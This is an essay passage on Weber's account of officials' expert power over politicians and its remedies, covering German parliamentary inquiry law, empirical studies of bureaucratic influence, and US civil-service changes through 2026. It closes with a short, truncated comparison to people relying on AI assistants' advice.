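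The gain disappears if the master replaces the treasury official with another engineer who wants an extra 10 million, because that engineer has no reason to correct an exaggeration that suits him too. Krishna and Morgan also proved that even opposed advisers do not reveal everything if each speaks only once. The master can learn the whole truth in a longer debate that allows rebuttal.

These results apply to a master who takes advice and then decides. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* reaches different conclusions about a master who delegates to experts. In that case, a second expert can help even if he is at least as biased as the first, and the master prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones.

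Because the Prussian service's recruits were conservative, a council of twelve officials was little better than one adviser on any question that divided conservatives from everyone else. The officials could still catch one another's honest mistakes, which the model leaves out. In Weber's view, rivalry among the Russian ministries did not help the tsar either. The minister in the model draws the right conclusion from everything he hears, but a real dilettante may need help even to follow the dispute.

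### The right of inquiry

Weber's main remedy was the right of inquiry (*Enquêterecht*), which the Reichstag lacked. He meant it to address both kinds of knowledge that gave officials power.

Weber wanted a parliamentary committee to get specialist knowledge by cross-examining experts under oath, with the responsible officials summoned to attend. He thought that having a deputy who happened to know the subject could not replace systematic questioning. Suppose the railway ministry says that a bridge cannot carry heavier trains. A committee can call both the ministry's engineer and an outside one, and make each respond to the other. The deputies cannot do the calculation, but they may learn that the two engineers agree about the steel and disagree only about how far it has rusted.

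The committee then needs a fact that training cannot supply. Weber argued that parliament can control the administration in particular cases only if it can get the facts without depending on the officials' good will. That may require reading the files, inspecting the place, or in extreme cases questioning witnesses under oath. In the bridge case, deputies could read the last inspection report, visit the bridge, and ask the inspector whether anyone had told him to change his findings. Weber wrote that the Reichstag was condemned to amateurism because it had no power to question experts, and also to ignorance because it had no access to the facts.

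Weber wanted deputies to use the right occasionally and otherwise keep it as a "rod of chastisement", since they had no time for huge studies. If the heads of departments knew that a committee could summon them, he thought, they would account for themselves without a summons. At the time, they often answered deputies' questions in a way that he considered insulting, and they could do so because nobody could check the answers. Parliament deterred false estimates in the budget example in the same way, by auditing only one in five. But officials will hardly fear a power that nobody has used for twenty years, or a committee whose members cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

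Weber's evidence came from Britain, where he credited parliamentary committee inquiries with much of the integrity of officials and with the political education of the public, who followed the proceedings in the press. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Britain had also begun to recruit officials by competitive examination, which could explain some of their integrity. And in the infected blood case, ministers went on repeating an answer that nobody had properly checked, even though Parliament had long had the power to hold such inquiries.

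He also thought that officials would benefit. Germans complained about bureaucracy in general terms because they never saw the problems officials faced. If committees made these problems public, he argued, people could offer useful criticism and appreciate good work.

### Why a minority should hold the right

Constitutional lawyers had one objection to the right of inquiry that Weber took seriously. The Reichstag controlled its own procedure, so its majority could refuse to hold an inquiry, or design one so that it never reached an unwelcome conclusion. He therefore proposed to let a minority of, say, one hundred of the 397 deputies demand an inquiry. The minority would also have the right to sit on the committee, ask questions and publish its own report.

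The objection becomes more serious if parliament gets the power Weber wanted for it. Under parliamentary government, ministers come from the majority, which has as much reason as the officials to keep a scandal quiet. Weber wanted publicity as a protection against a future majority that governed in its own interest. In England, he wrote, this protection had so far depended only on the parties' courtesy to one another.

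Weber argued for publicity, but he reserved military and diplomatic matters for small confidential committees. He thought the Reichstag's wartime Main Committee had shown why such committees were needed. Hundreds of people heard its discussions of diplomacy and submarine warfare, and some of what they heard reached the newspapers in distorted form. The large audience also made the discussions emotional.

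### From the proposal to German law

Röben (2002), in *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities*, reports that Article 34 of the 1919 Weimar constitution let one fifth of the members of parliament demand a committee of inquiry, and let the same proportion call for particular evidence. He links this minority right to Weber and adds that other European parliamentary systems had no equivalent.

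One early inquiry under the republic showed that a witness can exploit a committee. In November 1919 Paul von Hindenburg, who had commanded the army, appeared before deputies investigating the war. He largely ignored the chairman's questions and read out a prepared statement falsely claiming that Germany had lost because the army was stabbed in the back. The committee could summon him, but it could not stop him from using the hearing to spread this claim.

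West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 kept the right in Article 44 and set the threshold at a quarter of the Bundestag's members. The Bundestag (2001) set out the details in the Committees of Inquiry Act. If a quarter of its members ask for an inquiry, the Bundestag has to appoint a committee without delay, and the majority cannot change the subject of the inquiry without their consent. A quarter of the committee's members can insist that it take any admissible and obtainable evidence. If the majority refuses, they can ask an investigating judge at the Federal Court of Justice to decide.

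The act covers both of Weber's kinds of knowledge. Experts must give an impartial, complete and truthful opinion by an agreed date, and the committee can fine them up to 10,000 euros if they don't deliver it. Federal authorities must hand over files and allow inspections, within constitutional limits, and declare that their evidence is complete, so an official who leaves out an awkward report also makes a false declaration. A witness who refuses to testify without a lawful reason can be fined up to the same amount, and a judge can order up to six months' detention to make him testify.

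The act also gives deputies some help with reading the evidence. A quarter of the committee can require it to appoint a special investigator, who has up to six months to collect and sort the evidence and then recommends what to do next. The minority has less control over the choice of experts. It can demand expert evidence, but the whole committee chooses the expert and may pick one whom the majority prefers.

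On 8 April 2002 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on how far the minority's rights extend once a committee exists. The case concerned an inquiry into donations to political parties. The committee had rejected requests for evidence made by its Christian Democratic members, who were then in opposition, and had failed to take some evidence it had already agreed to hear. The court's *CDU/CSU parliamentary group partially successful in the proceedings* (2002) reports that some of these decisions violated Article 44. Without this limit on its power, a majority could grant an inquiry and then decline to call the witnesses who mattered.

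The case also shows that a minority may have motives of its own. The inquiry arose from a scandal over the Christian Democrats' secret donations. But the minority right does not depend on good motives, because deputies who want to embarrass their opponents will look for facts that the majority would prefer to leave alone, much as the treasury official in the bridge example has a reason to correct the engineer.

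The threshold of a quarter fails when the government's majority is very large. Between 2013 and 2017 the two opposition parties held only 127 of the Bundestag's 631 seats, just over the Weimar threshold of a fifth but well short of a quarter. The Bundestag changed its rules of procedure for that term so that 120 members could demand an inquiry. The opposition thus depended on the majority's goodwill, which is what Weber had wanted to avoid.

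Disputes over the minority's requests for evidence continue in the German states. On 30 June 2026 North Rhine-Westphalia's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof NRW (2026), ruled on a case brought by the minority on a committee investigating the terrorist attack of 23 August 2024. The committee had rejected the minority's requests for evidence. The court had earlier held that a committee must in principle grant such requests, and that any limits must come from constitutional law.

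### What a government may still withhold

A German government that refuses a committee's request for evidence has to give reasons, and the courts have become fairly strict about which reasons they accept. One committee investigated the intelligence services' part in American flights carrying terrorism suspects and in the kidnapping of people living in Germany. The government held back files and gave witnesses from the administration only limited permission to testify, so they declined to answer some questions. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Limited grant of permission to testify and refusal to surrender documents* (2009), the government had to explain what harm each disclosure would do, and could not simply make a sweeping appeal to the interests of the state.

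This ruling makes it harder to hide embarrassing files among sensitive ones, because a ministry can no longer use the same wording to refuse both. The Federal Constitutional Court added that the Bundestag shares responsibility for the interests of the state and has its own rules for protecting secrets. A general fear of leaks is therefore rarely a sufficient reason to withhold files, and neither is embarrassment, which the court regarded as an acceptable consequence of an inquiry.

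The government keeps some protection for its deliberations. Parliament's control normally covers only completed matters, so ministers can discuss a pending decision without a committee reading their papers. After the decision, a committee can in principle ask how they reached it. But the court held that the closer a request comes to the innermost discussions of the government, the stronger the committee's reasons have to be. Suspicion that someone broke the law counts heavily in the committee's favour.

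The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Federal Government's refusal to provide information on the use of informants* (2017) concerns written questions from two opposition parties, not an inquiry committee. The parties asked whether the intelligence services had had informants around the people suspected of involvement in the 1980 Munich Oktoberfest bombing. The court accepted that a government may usually refuse to answer such questions, because an answer could endanger an informant or discourage others from coming forward. It then considered how likely each answer was to expose anyone.

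One right-wing paramilitary group had about 400 members in 1980. The Federal Constitutional Court thought that revealing how many of them had been informants for the domestic intelligence agencies would identify nobody more than thirty years later, so the government should have disclosed the number. Informants for the foreign intelligence service would probably have belonged to a successor group with only 15 members. Even confirming that an informant existed in that group might have exposed him, so the government could refuse. It had no good reason, however, to conceal whether one suspect, who had died in 1981, had been an informant. The court also ruled that a government must give adequate reasons when it refuses, and cannot supply them later in court.

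Secrets that come from another country are harder for a committee to obtain. The Federal Constitutional Court's *In the particular case of NSA selector lists the Government's interest* (2016) concerned lists of search terms that the American National Security Agency had supplied to German foreign intelligence. A committee investigating the two agencies' cooperation wanted to see whether the Americans had used it to spy on German and European targets. The court agreed that the committee's right to evidence covered the lists, but let the government withhold them because the United States had not consented and handing them over might have damaged the cooperation on which German intelligence relied.

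The court gave the government considerable latitude in predicting that damage. It also gave weight to how much else the committee had learned, including the focus of the cooperation and the number of search terms that German intelligence had rejected. An independent expert had also examined the lists, but the court said this did not satisfy the committee's right to see them.

Von Achenbach and Nešković (2016), in *Selektoren-Urteil des BVerfG*, accused the court of diminishing parliament. Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of the committee, told DW that much of the intelligence service's illegal activity would now stay hidden (*Court rules out access to NSA's 'selectors' list*). They have a point, because the government under investigation was also the main judge of the harm that disclosure would cause. If courts accept the government's predictions of harm too readily, officials can keep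 material from parliament by obtaining it from abroad under a promise of secrecy. The court may still have been right in this case, since the Americans had said that the committee was an outsider and that they had not supplied the lists for its use.

### Research offices, ministers' advisers and expert commissions

Inquiries are too cumbersome for everyday questions, so parliaments and ministers have also looked for permanent help. The best-known legislative research offices serve the US Congress. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress created in 1974, estimates what bills would cost, so members need not rely on the president's figures. Such offices mainly supply specialist knowledge. They can find a flaw in a department's method but still get much of their raw data from departments.

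A minister's own advisers resemble Frederick William's cabinet. They owe their jobs to the minister and usually leave with him, so they have less reason than permanent officials to protect the department. In the conference paper *From advice to policy formulation and decision-making*, Hustedt, Kolltveit and Salomonsen (2015) compared advisers using interviews in Germany and Denmark and a survey of 283 former political appointees in Norway, 71 per cent of whom replied. Norwegian appointees helped draft policy options and make decisions. German ones mostly did strategic planning. Danish special advisers, who have no authority over the officials, varied between working closely on particular policies and advising on how to present them in the media.

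An adviser who reads drafts early can notice when officials have dropped an option before the minister has heard of it. But an adviser whose skill is handling the press is as much a dilettante about bridges as the minister. Hustedt and colleagues also found that policy work now took publicity into account from the start, which suggests that ministers often want advisers for reasons other than checking facts.

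Expert commissions bring in people from outside the government to work on a single problem. Weber expected governments to consult outside interests more and more, and thought this would increase officials' power, presumably because officials would add businessmen's practical knowledge to their own. A commission of independent academics ought to be a better check on a ministry, but the ministry usually helps set it up.

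In *Political and administrative control of expert groups*, Hesstvedt and Christensen (2021) studied how commissions are controlled in Norway. They interviewed 15 civil servants and 11 academics and assembled data on 413 commissions that had at least one academic member and reported between 1990 and 2018. Politicians influenced commissions mainly by writing the terms of reference and choosing the members. One commission had to assess whether a programme should continue, and a civil servant understood this as a request to propose cuts. None of the civil servants could recall a politician interfering after a commission had begun its work.

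Officials influenced the commissions at every stage. They wrote the first draft of the terms of reference and proposed the first list of names. They also staffed the secretariat, which usually wrote much of the report. Commissions had an average of 3.5 secretaries, about half of whom worked for the ministry that had appointed the commission. The finance ministry placed more of its own staff on commissions than other ministries did. One academic told Hesstvedt and Christensen that the secretariat had deleted agreed passages and added new ones between meetings. Another, who chaired a commission for the finance ministry, said the secretaries were furious when told to take instructions from the chair.

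Hesstvedt and Christensen measured political selection by counting academics who had served several times, but only under governments of the left or only under governments of the centre-right. These made up more than a fifth of the academics on an average commission. This figure probably overstates favouritism, because if both sides appointed people at random and equally often, half of those who served twice would serve the same side both times. The study did not establish whether any of this control changed what the commissions recommended, and academics often valued the officials' knowledge. Still, a minister who appoints a commission to test his department's advice should check who will write its report.

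### Politicians trained in committees

Under all of these remedies, someone without specialist training still has to judge the answers. Weber wanted politicians who had learned how administration works by examining it for years, though he did not expect them to know as much as the officials. He argued that they could learn this through committee work but not through set speeches in the full chamber. He claimed that every important English parliamentary leader had trained in committees and then passed through a series of departments, but he named none.

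A deputy with this training may still be unable to check an engineer's calculation, but he will have heard many officials explain why something is impossible and will remember which of them were wrong. He knows that a ministry keeps inspection reports and roughly what they should contain, so he can ask for one that is missing. Weber wanted such people to be full-time politicians with their own offices, staff and sources of information. He thought lawyers in private practice suited the work well because they could leave their practices more easily than businessmen could leave their firms, and because they were used to arguing a case against an opponent.

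The main difficulty was attracting able, independent people to parliament. Weber thought they would devote their lives to it only if it could lead to positions of real responsibility. In imperial Germany it rarely did, and under Article 9 of the constitution, deputies who entered the government lost their influence in their parties. He warned that unless this changed, the parties would use the new committees to win small favours for their supporters, and the committees would only hinder the administration. Officials wanted the leading posts for themselves, and Weber thought this was why they fought to keep parliament ignorant.

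## What studies of modern governments show

All these remedies assume that officials will steer their political masters if nobody stops them. Weber relied on historical examples and on what he saw of the German Empire, but political scientists have since looked for the effect in working governments. To test it, they have to separate three claims that Weber ran together: that officials have the opportunity to steer decisions, that they want to, and that they succeed. There is plenty of evidence that they have the opportunity, but much less that they regularly get their way.

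### The opportunity to steer

*Ministerial bureaucracies as stand-in agenda setters* compares officials' potential influence in 21 OECD countries. It looks at how each administration is organised, how much room politicians' preferences leave officials, and how easily officials can set the agenda in the politicians' place. A country could score highly even if its officials never exercised that influence.

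Much of officials' opportunity to influence ministers comes from the ministers' shortage of time. Derlien noted in *Public managers and politics* that a German minister often spent only a third of his working hours in his department, because he also had to promote its policies and keep his party's support. In the ministries of the German states, 78 per cent of division heads spoke to their superior two or three times a week, and 16 per cent once a week or less. Senior officials therefore had to judge which matters were important enough to bring to the minister.

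Many policies also begin well below the top. According to Bach and Wegrich (2020), in *Politicians and Bureaucrats in Executive Government*, Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf found in 1975 that the smallest units in German federal ministries wrote the first drafts of policies and often proposed them too. Edward Page and Bill Jenkins found in 2005 that middle-level British officials turned ministers' vague instructions into detailed policy. Page and Jenkins argued, according to Bach (2021) in *Bureaucracies and Policy Ideas*, that politicians who knew how to solve a problem well enough to give direct instructions would not need such officials. This supports Weber's view of the minister as a dilettante, but the head of the department may know little more than the minister about a draft written several levels below him.

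Frequent changes of minister should widen the gap in knowledge between ministers and officials. McAlary and Bryer (2026), in *Ministers reflect on the civil service*, report that British ministerial careers have become shorter since 1979. The Institute for Government, the London think tank that published their paper, counted eight ministers who left Keir Starmer's government in its first year, before any reshuffle. In ScienceNordic's *How much power do civil servants actually have?*, the Danish political scientist Heidi Salomonsen suggests that each new minister gives officials another chance to shape priorities, though she adds that nobody has documented this effect.

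British officials change jobs often too. David Lidington, who was justice secretary in 2017–18, told the Institute for Government that a longer-serving minister could supply the memory that officials should have had. Weber assumed that officials stay while politicians come and go. If both change jobs often, they may depend on files that nobody remembers writing, as British ministers and officials did when they repeated the false answer on infected blood.

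Andrews and Gilmore (2025), in *The evolving practice of UK Government ministers*, interviewed former ministers and found that ministers had come to put more emphasis on delivering policies over 25 years. A minister who follows a policy through and stays long enough to see its results can learn which of his officials' predictions were wrong.

### Testing whether officials use it

Researchers can seldom watch an official slant a briefing, and officials who slant one have little reason to admit it. Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2021), in *How bureaucrats shape political decisions*, tried to get around this problem with survey experiments, using data from politicians and officials in five political systems. They reasoned that officials have limited influence over decisions through information unless they are willing to use it for that purpose, politicians rely on it, and its presentation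 affects what politicians want.

The researchers measured willingness with a list experiment. Some officials saw a list of uncontroversial statements, and others saw the same list with one sensitive statement added. Each official reported only how many statements he agreed with. Suppose the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5. If the lists were assigned at random, the difference of 0.4 implies that about 40 per cent agreed with the sensitive statement. The researchers cannot tell which officials these were, so an official can answer honestly without exposing himself.

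The researchers gave the politicians a decision board, a web page offering pieces of information from different sources. They then counted how often the politicians chose to read information from officials. This avoids asking politicians outright whether they depend on officials, which they might deny for fear of looking incompetent.

The remaining tests concerned how officials present information. An earlier conference paper, *The Political Power of Bureaucrats* by Blom-Hansen, Bækgaard and Serritzlew, described experiments on politicians in the United States, Italy, Belgium and Denmark. These drew on the finding that people weigh losses differently from gains. For example, an official can truthfully tell a council that a reform will keep 90 of its 100 village schools open, or that it will close ten, but the council may be more likely to reject the reform if he describes the closures. In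 *Information and trust in political-administrative systems*, Bækgaard, Blom-Hansen and colleagues also proposed to test the effects of highlighting some relevant facts over others and of naming a source whose ideology the politician shares.

The 2021 study found support for all three conditions. Officials were generally willing to use information to influence decisions, politicians relied on the information officials gave them, and how it was presented affected politicians' preferences. This is good evidence against the idea that officials' professional ethics rule out such influence. But this willingness can include practices that an official may see as simply doing his job, such as opening a memorandum with the strongest evidence for the policy he thinks best.

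A survey also leaves out most of what restrains people in a ministry. An official who slants a real briefing may have to face the same minister when the policy fails, but risks nothing by agreeing with a statement on an anonymous list. A politician filling in a questionnaire has only one text to go on, whereas at work he can telephone a trade association, ask a party colleague or send the paper back. Blom-Hansen and colleagues acknowledged that the decision board was somewhat artificial.

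Separate tests also can't show how often the conditions occur together. Suppose that 40 per cent of officials are willing to slant their advice, that politicians rely on it in 60 per cent of cases, and that slanted wording shifts their support for a proposal by 10 percentage points. If these are independent, the average shift is 0.4 × 0.6 × 10, or 2.4 points. That could decide a close vote, but it would not amount to domination. The effect would be larger if the willing officials tended to write the most important briefings, and a survey can't show whether they do.

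Blom-Hansen and colleagues open their article with Allison's early version of the Cuban air strike story. Allison later revised the story, so the article's experiments are better evidence for its argument than this opening example.

McAlary and Bryer draw on interviews with nearly 200 British ministers, whose accounts of how officials treated their decisions differ. Baroness Warsi, a Foreign Office minister, said that officials agreed with her priorities but did not necessarily change their own. Baroness Fairhead, a trade minister, recalled officials who promised to do things that never got done. But when Michael Fallon, as defence secretary, chose an option his officials had ranked below two others, they carried it out at once. Jeremy Hunt, a former chancellor, complained that officials lacked the confidence to tell him when an idea was "barmy".

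These interviews are poor evidence of officials' motives. Officials may leave a task undone because they are obstructing the minister, but they may also be overworked or waiting for another department. Former ministers have a reason to blame others for what they failed to achieve, although many praised their officials warmly. Francis Maude, who was in charge of the Cabinet Office, described inaction that can be explained without a hidden agenda. When he criticised wasteful government purchasing, a retired head of a department remarked that everyone had known about it for ages, and Maude asked why nobody had done anything.

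### Looking for effects on policy

To prove that officials steered a decision, a researcher would have to know what their political master would have chosen if well informed. Nobody can observe that directly, so most studies compare places where officials are stronger with places where they are weaker.

In *The Bureaucracy and the Policy Agenda* (2018), Baekgaard, Mortensen and Seeberg coded the agendas of 98 Danish municipal councils over seven years. Councils dealt with more issues, and more varied ones, where administrative professionals made up a larger share of the staff. The effect was weaker where elected representatives were more involved in making policy, which fits Weber's belief that politicians gain control by doing detailed work themselves.

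The study shows that professionals influence councils, but it may not show that they steer them. A professional who puts a leaking sewer on the agenda is probably telling councillors something they would want to know. Causation could also run the other way, because a council with ambitious plans has reason to hire more professionals.

Research on whether left-wing and right-wing governments adopt different policies has a matching weakness. Baekgaard, Blom-Hansen and Serritzlew (2015), in *When Politics Matters*, complained that it was almost impossible to find a study that controlled for the influence of permanent officials. If towns that elect the left also tend to employ officials who favour spending, a researcher may credit the party with what the officials did.

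Some of the best evidence that officials change policy comes from the political scientist Johan Christensen's 2013 comparison of tax reform in New Zealand and Ireland. According to Bach, New Zealand became a pioneer of market-oriented tax reform, while Ireland kept to a more conventional policy. New Zealand's finance officials were mostly specialist economists recruited through open competition. They had clear, shared ideas about taxation and pressed them on politicians. Irish officials were generalists in a closed career service, and they followed their ministers' lead much more.

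Ireland and New Zealand differ in many ways besides their finance ministries, so the comparison is only suggestive. It does add something to Weber's account, because Irish officials presumably also knew more about tax than their ministers did, but this did not give them the same influence. New Zealand's officials had a common training and agreed on what to do, so a minister who asked several of them for advice would have heard much the same answer from each.

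Bach also warns that case studies in this field often start from a policy that officials are known to have shaped. Such studies can show how officials prevailed, but not how often officials fail.

Page's *Policy Without Politicians* covers 52 decrees issued between 2005 and 2008 in France, Britain, Germany, Sweden, the United States and the European Union. Governments make such rules largely out of public view, so officials' power should show most clearly there. According to Bach, Page found that direct political control varied substantially. This casts some doubt on the claim that officials' power is normally overwhelming, although a minister can be closely involved in a decree and still depend on what officials tell him about it.

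The Danish political scientist Jørgen Grønnegaard Christensen told ScienceNordic that officials have the most influence where politicians take little interest. His examples were the routine updating of uncontroversial laws and technical choices, such as whether trains should run on diesel or electricity. Even on these matters, he said, officials must take care not to lay traps for their minister. If he is right, officials decide many matters but have much less freedom on the issues that parties fight elections over.

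### How officials and politicians divide the work

The best-known interview study is by Joel Aberbach, Robert Putnam and Bert Rockman, who published it in 1981 after questioning about 700 officials and 600 politicians in seven Western countries. They compared the answers with four "images" of how the two groups might share the work:

| Image | Politicians | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Make policy | Carry it out |
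| Facts and interests | Take sides and pursue values | Supply neutral facts and expertise |
| Broad and narrow interests | Speak for unorganised citizens | Speak for the organised groups they deal with |
| Hybrid | Do much the same job as officials | Do much the same job as politicians |

Bach considers complete separation and a complete hybrid equally unrealistic, although ministers' personal advisers come close to the hybrid. The image of broad and narrow interests explains how an honest official can acquire a bias. An official in an agriculture ministry may hear from farmers every day but hardly ever from people who buy bread. He can come to see the farmers' problems as the real ones without deciding to favour them.

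These images describe what each side contributes, so they don't show who wins when the two disagree. Baekgaard, Blom-Hansen and Serritzlew (2022), in *How politicians see their relationship with top bureaucrats*, thought a focus on roles alone was too narrow and surveyed 3,384 local politicians in four countries about seven dimensions of the relationship. But a politician whose officials steer him skilfully may still report that he gets on very well with them.

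### Did Weber generalise from Prussia?

Carl Friedrich, a German-born political scientist at Harvard, objected in 1952 that Weber's model reflected a Prussian enthusiasm for military organisation and left little room for consultation or cooperation. Weber did draw his most vivid cases from Germany and Russia, but he treated them as severe examples of a general tendency, and argued that a politician needs a source of power outside the administration to resist it. Bach and Wegrich point out that political leaders in modern democracies usually have such a source because voters choose them. Where elected ministers do control their officials, Weber's remedy may be working. But if elected ministers are now part of normal conditions, his defenders can't also say that officials' power is overwhelming under those conditions.

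Other critics have doubted that officials form a united group. Derlien observed that even the absolutist Prussian bureaucracy was at times a collection of conflicting provincial and social interests, which fits the trouble Frederick had with councillors who protected their own land. Lloyd and Susanne Rudolph argued in 1979 that power struggles and older ties of personal loyalty persist inside modern administrations and do not always harm them. Weber knew about such conflicts, but the tsar in his example could not judge between quarrelling ministries. Divisions among officials therefore weaken Weber's claim most where ministers have the time and experience to question both sides.

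A different objection is that officials mostly give politicians what they want. Friedrich called part of this the rule of anticipated reactions, by which subordinates adjust to what a superior would do without waiting for an order. Page and Jenkins saw it among British officials, who knew that a minister would eventually have to approve their proposals and looked for clues in the government's general policy, their past dealings with the minister and what outside groups told them. Mayntz and Scharpf likewise described a largely silent dialogue between German officials and their political leaders.

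But an official only has to anticipate what the minister will accept, which may be quite different from what the minister would choose with full information. Suppose a minister will approve any sum between 30 and 70 million marks for bridges, but would choose 40 million if he had read the inspection reports. An official who wants to spend more can propose 70 million, which is within the minister's limits but 30 million more than the minister would have chosen.

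Bach describes Mireille Paquet's study of a team of officials who wrote an immigration policy under a broad political mandate. Their superiors had left the main problem essentially undefined, and the officials defined it themselves. When pressure later came from above to reword the policy to suit the government's agenda, the officials had to make changes, but the mandate that had limited them at the start also helped them keep the policy's core.

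Bach finds little evidence that individual officials pursue the selfish aims Niskanen described. He thinks it more plausible that their preferences come from the organisation, as officials learn their office's way of seeing problems and defend its territory. Weber's defenders can accept this, because in the advice model an engineer who sincerely cares too much about bridges misleads the minister just as much as one who wants a bigger budget, and is probably harder to suspect.

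Derlien also rejected the division between politicians who set goals and officials who find means. He thought it described how governments justify decisions but was a poor guide to how they reach them, since proposals move up and down a ministry and both the goals and the facts change on the way. This is a strong objection to Weber's account of how ministries work, but a much weaker one to his view of who should answer for the result. Derlien agreed that no minister can know everything his department does.

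### Replacing officials with allies

Ministers who distrust their officials can also replace them. Derlien noted that ministers all over the world try to promote people who share their convictions, because such people need less instruction and supervision. But an ally may know less than the person he replaces.

The case for political appointments depends on how biased the existing officials are, which the studies have found so hard to measure. In the bridge example, a permanent official who wants to spend 10 million marks too much gives such vague advice that the minister's typical error is about 18 million. If the minister replaces him with an ally who shares his aims exactly but can tell only whether the bridges need more or less than 50 million, the minister spends 25 or 75 million, and his typical error falls to about 14 million. If the permanent official's bias were only 5 million, the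 typical error with his advice would be about 13 million, and the minister would do slightly better to keep him.

The threat of dismissal can also lead an official to report whatever the minister already believes. The minister then learns nothing, and his typical error returns to 29 million marks, the same as with no adviser. McAlary and Bryer argue that British officials can be honest because their careers do not depend on ministers' favour. But Hunt's timid officials had that protection, so job security is evidently not enough to make officials candid.

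The OECD's *Study on the Political Involvement in Senior Staffing* accepts that a new government with no say over senior posts might be unable to change direction. It adds that public services need protection from partisan misuse and technical capacity that survives a change of government. Bach and Wegrich report good evidence that close links between political and administrative careers harm the quality of government, but most of it concerns officials outside the ministries that make policy. They also note an argument from research on American presidents that a president can accept less competent loyalists in agencies he cares little about, but needs people who are both loyal and able in the agencies responsible for his main policies.

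Voters may not want politicians to have complete control. *The Unelected Hand* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024) models a politician and an official who each propose a policy. If the proposals differ, the official's prevails with a fixed probability. Voters see only the outcome, and either person may be corrupt. An honest politician may refuse a justified tax cut for banks because voters would take it as a sign of corruption and remove him. This pandering gains him less if officials often override him, so he may stop. But corrupt officials can use the same influence, so an intermediate amount of it can be best for voters.

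### The United States since January 2025

President Donald Trump has gone further than most elected leaders in trying to break officials' hold on policy. In 2020 he ordered a new job category, Schedule F, for officials with influence over policy. President Joe Biden cancelled it before any officials had moved into it. Trump revived it in January 2025, and it is now called Schedule Policy/Career. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*, the government's personnel office completed the regulations for it in February 2026.

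On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an order that moved about 8,000 posts into the category, fewer than the 50,000 his administration had earlier expected to move. Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms* (2026) reports that 97 per cent of the posts were at the top grade of the ordinary civil service or at senior level. The people in these posts include policy analysts and officials who draft regulations or help decide who gets federal grants. They became "at-will" employees, whom an agency can remove without the usual procedures, and lost the right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that reviews dismissals.

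Trump's supporters argue that voters elect a president to carry out his policies and that officials who cannot be dismissed can resist them, an argument Weber would have recognised. In the order, Trump cited research in which only about two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and a quarter thought they could remove a seriously poor performer. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promised that the posts would remain career jobs with non-partisan hiring, and that agencies would ignore political affiliation when dismissing people. It also cited a poll in which most senior officials said they would ignore a lawful order from Trump if they thought it bad policy, but Global Government Forum notes that the White House gave no source.

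Unions and other opponents expect agencies to dismiss people for political reasons and frighten the rest into silence. About 94 per cent of the more than 40,000 public comments on the proposed rule opposed it, though commenters are not a representative sample of the public. Groups that work to improve government management said that in American states that already employ officials at will, results for productivity had been mixed and reports of favouritism had increased.

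The Washington Examiner's *Unions condemn Trump order making federal workers 'at-will' employees* reports that officials can be removed for "subversion of presidential directives", among other grounds. That describes an official who quietly blocks an order, but an impatient superior may also apply it to one who warns that the order is illegal or will fail. The official no longer has an independent board to judge which of these he did.

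Trump also created a category for outsiders, Schedule G, through an order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). People in it do policy work and normally leave with the president who appointed them. *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the administration has begun to use Schedule G, although no regulation yet sets it up. The personnel office replied that the president's order and its own guidance were sufficient.

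The administration tried to get official information more directly through the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a cost-cutting team that the businessman Elon Musk led in practice. In early 2025 its members, many of them new to government, sought access to agency databases, saying they needed it to find fraud and waste. David Lebryk, the most senior career official at the Treasury, left after a dispute over access to the system that makes most federal payments. Opponents sued, arguing that the access broke privacy law. A district judge restricted the team's use of Social Security records, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court let the team use them while the case continued.

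A president can order officials to hand over a database, but he still needs somebody who understands what is in it. In February 2025 Musk published a table of Social Security records in which millions of people over 100 were not marked as dead, and suggested that it pointed to enormous fraud. The agency's inspector general had already examined about 18.9 million such records in 2023 and found that almost none of these people were receiving payments. Someone who knew the system could have explained that the records were out of date.

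Many of those people have left. Federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, according to a figure the news site Government Executive published alongside Wagner's *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (2026). The June order came later, so it cannot have caused these losses. The figure also covers employees of every kind, so it does not show how much expertise was lost. An agency might lose a hundred clerks without much harm, or be unable to run a programme after losing two specialists. According to a headline beside Wagner's *Trump strips civil-service protections from thousands of feds* (2026), Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon had cut its workforce with little analysis before or since. If so, even the people who made the cuts may not know what knowledge was lost.

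The changes were still spreading in August 2026. Heckman's *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (2026) reported that the department was looking for more posts to convert. Wagner's *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (2026) described agencies that were advertising new jobs as at-will or likely to become at-will.

The courts have resisted a broader claim that Article II of the constitution, which sets out the president's powers, lets him dismiss officials regardless of civil service law. In October Judge Jesse Furman rejected the claim, writing that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). On 4 December *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reported that another such case could go ahead. Unions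 have also sued over Schedule Policy/Career itself.

It is too early to say whether Trump now gets better advice or only less resistance. He has gained power over officials, but Congress, which also has to control the administration, has not. Wagner's *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* (2026) reports that the administration published so little about the 8,000 posts that outsiders struggled to work out the order's scope. Officials in those posts who want to report wrongdoing must now rely on their own agency to investigate, instead of an independent office.

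## AI assistants and users who cannot judge their advice

People who ask an AI assistant for advice can be in much the same position as Weber's minister. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that answers questions in ordinary conversation, using a large language model, which is a statistical model that a company has trained on a very large amount of text. Suppose a tenant wants to leave her flat early, and an assistant tells her that the lease does not allow it. She has the right to ignore this advice, but she can judge it no better than the minister could judge his official's warning against abolishing a tax.

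### Knowledge, files and reasons

The tenant lacks specialist knowledge, but she can check the advice she gets more easily than a minister can. She can ask another company's assistant the same question in a minute, and she can also pay a lawyer to review the answer. However, the second assistant may have learned from many of the same texts and could repeat the same mistake.

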